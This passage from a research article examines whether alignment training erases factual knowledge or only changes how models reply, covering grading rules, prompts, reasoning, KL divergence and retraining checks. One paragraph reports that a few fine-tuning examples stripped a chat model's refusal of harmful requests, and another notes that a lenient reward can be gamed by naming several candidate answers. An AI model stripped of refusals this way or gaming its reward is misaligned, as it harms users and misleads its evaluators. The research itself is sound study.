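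Since all these weights are public, researchers could measure KL for the same pairs and plot it against sample-wise forgetting. Pairs that include a base model would be hard to interpret because a base model often continues past its answer and writes further questions, while a tuned model stops. The KL over whole responses could therefore be large even if both models gave the same answer every time. Reasoning models trained from instruction-tuned ones, such as s1.1, LIMO and OpenThinker, would be better candidates, although their long chains of reasoning would also add to the KL. Measuring KL only over the final answer would reduce this problem.

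## Format changes and elicitation effects

Alignment training changes how a model replies, so it can raise or lower a knowledge score without adding or removing facts. The change in replies also increases the model's KL divergence from its reference. Both axes of a plot of retention against KL divergence can therefore be misleading.

### How programs mark answers

Many closed-book benchmarks score replies by comparing their text with a list of accepted answers. Under the strictest rule, exact match, a reply counts as correct only if it equals a listed answer. Suppose a model outputs "Canberra" before alignment training and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" afterwards. Its exact-match score on that question falls from 100% to zero, although the model has retained the fact.

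Milder mismatches can also look like forgetting. If a model knows 60% of the answers and the grading program accepts 95% of its correct replies, it scores 57%. If a new style lowers the acceptance rate to 80%, the score falls to 48%, as if the model had lost about one in six of the facts it knew. Acceptance rates can be even lower, as with the answer key that Yue and Vance used for NQ-open, which rejected more than a third of correct answers.

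A more lenient rule accepts any reply that contains a listed answer. This rule does not penalize full sentences, but a model can score by mentioning several candidates. In the earlier example, the reference model answers "Canberra" 60% of the time, "Sydney" 30% and "Melbourne" 10%. If training taught it to name two different cities, drawn from the same distribution, "Canberra" would appear in 92% of its replies. The model that training had pushed towards "Sydney" answered "Canberra" only 24% of the time, but if it also learned to name two cities, it would mention Canberra in 87% of its replies. It would then score higher than the reference model's original 60%, even though training had made it much more likely to favour the wrong city.

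A language model acting as judge avoids most of these errors. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to label each reply as correct, incorrect, partly correct or other, and computed accuracy from the first two labels. Fewer than 5% of replies were labelled partly correct or other. A GPT-5 judge agreed with the Gemini judge 98.2% of the time.

### Chat templates, examples and context

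A chat template wraps a conversation in fixed markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Aligned models have seen one throughout alignment training, while ordinary pretraining text has none. Base models usually get a few-shot prompt instead, which starts with several solved examples that show the model it should answer briefly and stop. No single prompt is neutral between the two, since a plain question departs from the aligned model's usual format and a chat template from the base model's.

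To find out which facts a model has stored, Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and, for each one, gave the model the article up to the word before the answer. A base model would naturally complete the sentence, but models trained to answer questions sometimes continued it in another plausible way that never stated the fact. The researchers therefore added a version in which a direct question followed the same passage. They counted a fact as encoded if the model got either version right in more than half of the replies that the judge could mark.

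A fact counted as known only if the model also passed four questions without the passage, two asking for the fact's object and two asking for its subject. By these definitions, the strongest GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 26% to 34% of them without reasoning first. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since one success out of two is much easier than four out of four. Still, the results suggest that when a strong model answers incorrectly, it has often stored the fact but failed to recall it.

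Obscure facts were especially hard to recall, even when the model had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-read fifth. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 63.3% and 84.6% respectively. If alignment training makes recall slightly harder in general, a model could therefore start failing closed-book questions about obscure facts first, even though its weights still encode those facts.

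The wording of the question mattered much less than the context. Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings and found no significant differences. But these tests compared whole distributions of scores, so they could miss a model that failed on some facts with one wording and on different facts with the other.

Training can also improve a score by teaching the model the format of the test. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, on documents about new facts. Its recall of old facts rose slightly at first, although the documents contained none of them. The model had become more likely to continue a prompt with an answer.

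### Reasoning before answering

Alignment training often changes whether a model reasons before it answers, and for how long. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect in *Thinking to Recall* by testing models whose reasoning users can switch on and off. The weights are the same in both modes, so any difference in accuracy comes from elicitation. The table shows the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,000 questions from each of two closed-book tests. SimpleQA-Verified is a cleaned subset of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions contains simple questions built from templates.

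| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified (%) | EntityQuestions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| "Let me think." repeated to the length of the model's reasoning | 26.2 | 55.4 |
| The model's own reasoning | 27.9 | 56.9 |

Meaningless filler produced roughly three quarters of the gain on the first test and nearly nine tenths on the second. Gekhman and colleagues explain that each extra token gives the network more computation before it answers. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew with filler length up to about 2,000 tokens, then shrank.

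Related facts that the model recalls while reasoning also help it answer. The model named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly, but got the name right after listing the kings in order. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts from the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and added the rest to the question with reasoning switched off. These facts improved recall more than filler of similar length. False facts reduced recall. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in the reasoning were true, but 26.4% when at least one was false. Some of that difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but a smaller gap remained when comparing responses to the same question.

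Comparing a direct-answering model before training with a reasoning model after training could therefore show a gain of 7 to 11 points with no change in knowledge, or hide a real loss of the same size. Turning reasoning on for both models may not be enough to fix this. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step, and concluded that by default they do not reason in the best way for recall.

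### Do reasoning models know more facts?

On PopQA, reasoning models mostly scored higher than instruction-tuned models from the same family. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three prompts to test whether the reasoning models know more facts or recall the same facts more easily. They asked only for an answer in the first prompt and for an answer and an explanation in the second. In the third, a "structured" prompt, they told the model to recall related people, places or categories step by step before answering. The table averages the scores of all eight model pairs.

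| Prompt | Instruction-tuned models (%) | Reasoning models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.4 | 44.1 |
| Answer with an explanation | 42.8 | 49.4 |
| Structured | 47.1 | 49.8 |

The structured prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' average by almost 10 points, more than the original gap between the two kinds of model. The prompt contains no answers, so the models must already have had these facts in their weights. The average gap shrank from nearly 7 points to less than 3, although for Kimi-K2 it grew from 7.3 points to 8.6. The remaining gap could reflect either better access to facts or extra facts.

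The choice of prompt can reverse a comparison between a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On MedConceptsQA, a multiple-choice test of medical codes, the base version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 22.1% when it had to answer directly and 40.4% with the structured prompt. The instruction-tuned version scored 37.9%. Instruction tuning could therefore seem to add a lot of medical knowledge or remove a little, depending on the base model's prompt.

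Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled training experiment. They trained Qwen3 8B on 731 PopQA questions that it had failed to answer in three attempts and whose subject and answer never appeared near each other in Dolma, a large public collection of pretraining text. They then tested it on 208 questions that it had also failed to answer three times, but whose subject and answer often appear together in Dolma. The two sets covered different kinds of fact. For example, the training questions asked about directors and authors, while the test questions asked about composers and capitals. If training improved the test scores, the model had probably learned to retrieve facts that it already stored.

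| Training on the rare facts | Test questions answered correctly (of 208) |
|---|---|
| SFT on the listed answers | 2 |
| The model's own correct replies, sampled once | 5 |
| The model's own correct replies, sampled again for every batch | 20 |
| GRPO with replies sampled once | 7 |
| GRPO with replies sampled again in every epoch | 16 |
| GRPO with replies sampled again before every update | 21 |

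Reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 0% to 10.1%, compared with 1.0% for SFT. Fresh replies mattered more than the choice of algorithm, and Chen and colleagues found much the same for forgetting.

The starting score of 0% exaggerates how hard these facts were to reach, because the researchers had selected questions that the model got wrong. A model that answers a question correctly one time in five still has a 51% chance of failing three times in a row. But if chance explained most of the later successes, the SFT model should have had many as well. The scoring is a stronger reason for doubt, because the reward during reinforcement learning accepted any reply that contained a listed answer. The model could therefore have learned to mention several candidates, which would also have inflated the test result if the test used the same rule. Some of the "unseen" facts may also have been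 in Qwen's pretraining data, which its developer has not published and for which Dolma is only a stand-in.

As further evidence that the facts themselves stay intact, Zhang and colleagues compared the internal representations of base and trained models. Representations of medical facts written as statements changed less than those of questions about them. In the instruction-tuned model, however, the difference was too small to be strong evidence, since similarity to the base model was 0.976 for statements and 0.966 for questions.

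### How style uses up the KL budget

The KL axis is just as sensitive to the form of a reply. Sorting replies by style splits reverse KL into two parts, in the same way as sorting them into refusals and answers:

KL( p ‖ q ) = KL( styles ) + Σ p(style) · KL( answers in that style )

Suppose the reference model gives a one-word answer 99% of the time and a full sentence 1% of the time. Training reverses these shares but leaves the probability of each city unchanged within each style. The first term is 0.98 × ln 99 = 4.5 nats and the second is zero. In the earlier example, training that made "Sydney" the most likely answer produced 0.37 nats, less than a tenth as much. One model can therefore appear to keep its facts at a high divergence because most of that divergence comes from style, while another loses facts at a much lower divergence.

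Part of the KL divergence from alignment training comes from the first few words of a reply. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO to the SFT model it started from. They estimated the reverse KL at each token position on 1,000 general instructions, sampling 1,000 possible next tokens each time. The divergence was high at the start of a reply and fell sharply as the reply went on, which means the two models continue the same opening in similar ways.

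In a separate experiment, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a length-corrected win rate against a fixed opponent of 21.5% without DPO, 24.9% after DPO on full replies, and 25.2% after DPO on only the first half of each reply. The first half of the replies therefore contained most of what the model learned from the preference data.

These results fit the idea that preference training mainly changes how a reply begins, for instance whether it opens with a greeting, a refusal or the answer itself. They don't prove it, because the opening also affects much of the content that follows. The results also come from requests that call for long replies. A trivia answer may be only a few tokens long, so a large divergence at the start could fall on the fact itself. Measuring the same curve on closed-book questions would show whether it does.

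In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed reinforcement learning select a format. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text and three sets of solved problems. The solutions were in a simple style of Python in one set, TinyGSM, in a different style of code in the second, and in ordinary language in the third, so the researchers could recognise which set a reply imitated. They then used PPO to train the models on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer in any format.

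With a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001), the small model switched almost entirely to the TinyGSM format within the first pass through the problems, and its accuracy rose most during the switch. With a stronger penalty (β = 0.01), it preferred the same format but still wrote some solutions in ordinary language. Both runs solved about the same share of problems on a single attempt. However, pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts, declined slightly with the weaker penalty and stayed stable with the stronger one. The stronger penalty thus preserved some alternative ways of answering that a single attempt doesn't reveal.

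In theory, even the weaker KL penalty should have preserved the mix of formats, because correct answers in different formats earn the same reward and therefore keep their relative odds in the exact solution to the penalized objective. One small model began with 28% of its answers in the TinyGSM format and 62% in the other code format, yet it ended up using TinyGSM almost exclusively. Moving all answers into a format with an initial share of 28% requires a KL divergence of at least −ln 0.28 = 1.27 nats, even if nothing else changes.

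Training also standardised much smaller details. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM at first mixed two kinds of quotation mark in its code comments, but after training it used only one. If it had initially used them equally often, this change alone would add ln 2 = 0.69 nats of KL divergence, nearly twice as much as the switch to "Sydney".

Models did not always settle on the best format. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the second code set in pretraining, the small model settled on that set's format, although its TinyGSM solutions had been more accurate at the start, and its accuracy then fell. On a benchmark, this would look like a loss of mathematical ability, but at least part of the drop came from a poor choice of format. The experiments don't test factual recall, but a model that learns to answer trivia questions in an unsuitable format could lose points in the same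 way.

### When lost abilities return

If a fact reappears when the prompt changes, and the new prompt doesn't reveal it, the fact must still have been in the weights. Palit and colleagues cite *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) for the finding that a different prompt can restore capabilities lost in fine-tuning.

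Brief retraining is another way to test whether a model has retained facts. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on facts about 100,000 invented people, such as their birthdays and employers, and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. At each checkpoint, the researchers trained a copy of the model once through half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and those from the end of training scored 96%.

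The split into halves largely rules out the possibility that retraining taught the answers again, since one invented person's birthday cannot be inferred from another's. Retraining instead restored the ability to answer this kind of question, which the paper calls task alignment. However, 4% of the answers did not return, so not all of the forgetting was "spurious".

The objection is stronger against the paper's safety experiment. Llama 2 7B Chat initially resisted every harmful request on a standard test. After training on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient agent, it resisted none. Training on ten refusals brought its score back to about 99%. Refusing is a single general behaviour that ten examples might well teach from scratch, so this recovery is much weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived.

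Palit and colleagues found that forgotten facts can partly return without retraining on old material. They trained a small transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B, whose attributes, such as cities, came from lists with no overlap. They then trained it only on new people with attributes from B's list. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

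To explain the collapse, they split the change in each old fact's logits into two parts:

change for one fact = average change for all facts of that kind + remainder

Subtracting the average change removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. Training had raised the scores of all the answers on B's list together, so they outranked group A's answers, whose order relative to each other had hardly changed. Part of this shared shift reversed once the model had learned the new facts individually. The rest kept growing and gradually caused permanent damage to the old facts.

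OLMo 2 1B showed a similar collapse. Recall of old facts recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, but not when they were about real products and their manufacturers. Recall probably failed to recover in the second case because the type of product helps predict the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful. In both cases, the researchers restored recall of most old facts by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

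This edit moves the weights partway back towards the original model, so it could in principle reintroduce some of that model's facts. The recovery during training on invented people doesn't have this weakness, because that training contained only new facts.

The fine-tuning that caused the forgetting in these experiments used neither a KL penalty nor human preferences. Alignment training might cause a similar shift if most of the rewarded replies begin in similar ways, but nobody in these studies tested that. Palit and colleagues also found that higher learning rates deepened the reversible collapse, so some of the accuracy that Yamamoto and Kawahara's DPO models lost at the highest learning rate may also have been recoverable.

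### A procedure for measuring retention

Researchers have already used most of the checks that would distinguish lost facts from changes in how a model replies, but usually only one or two at a time. A full measurement would apply the same checks to the reference model and every trained checkpoint.

The first step is to ask for each fact in several ways. The questions from Calderon and colleagues are a good starting point because they vary the context, wording and direction. Each question should appear with and without the chat template, first with reasoning off and then with it on. If a model stops recalling a fact under one prompt but still recalls it under the others, the loss is due to the prompt. At ten questions per fact and eight replies per question, their 2,150 facts require 172,000 replies for each model and reasoning mode. They estimate that profiling a frontier model costs about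 $500, so testing dozens of checkpoints of a small open model should be affordable.

The second step is to block refusals, as Yue and Vance did, so that a cautious model isn't scored as having forgotten a fact. A fixed opening such as "The capital of Australia is" also removes differences in style and leaves much less text that the scoring program could parse incorrectly.

The third step is to sample repeatedly, because a single greedy answer can't show whether the model has lost a fact or now ranks it slightly below a wrong answer. A correct answer with a 1% chance on each attempt has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, but only an 8% chance in eight. More attempts also produce more lucky guesses. Sampling the same number of times on questions the reference model never answered correctly gives an estimate of how often this happens, without assuming, as Harmon and colleagues'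 correction does, that models guess evenly.

Fourth, for models that expose their probabilities, researchers should compare the right answer with the most likely wrong answer of the same kind:

margin = log p(right answer) − log p(best wrong answer)

Each probability should include every accepted spelling. The reference model's margin for "Canberra" over "Sydney" is ln(0.60/0.30) = 0.69. If the model learns to refuse 98% of the time but keeps the same odds between the cities, their probabilities fall to 0.012 and 0.006, and the margin is still 0.69. In the model that prefers "Sydney", the margin is −1.10. Accuracy under greedy decoding would be zero for both the refusing model and the model that prefers "Sydney". The margin cancels any shift that changes the probabilities of all answers of one kind by the same factor, so it can reveal gradual damage to individual facts before any answer changes.

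The fifth step is to measure KL divergence separately on chat prompts and factual prompts, so that a new chat style isn't counted as a change in factual answers. On the factual prompts, researchers should measure it once over whole replies and once over the answer alone, after a fixed opening. Only the second measurement isolates the change in the answers. For the model that switched from one word to full sentences, the first would give 4.5 nats and the second zero.

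Brief retraining can then test whether the facts that still seem lost remain stored in the model. The model would be retrained on half of them and tested on the other half, as in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. An equal number of facts that the reference model never knew should go through the same procedure. If the held-out old facts return and the unknown ones don't, the retraining has restored access to stored facts. If both groups improve equally, it has probably taught the model to guess better.

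A fact may still be in the weights even if the model fails to recall it on every one of these tests, because each test detects only what it elicits. The final count of unrecalled facts is therefore an upper limit on how many the model has forgotten.
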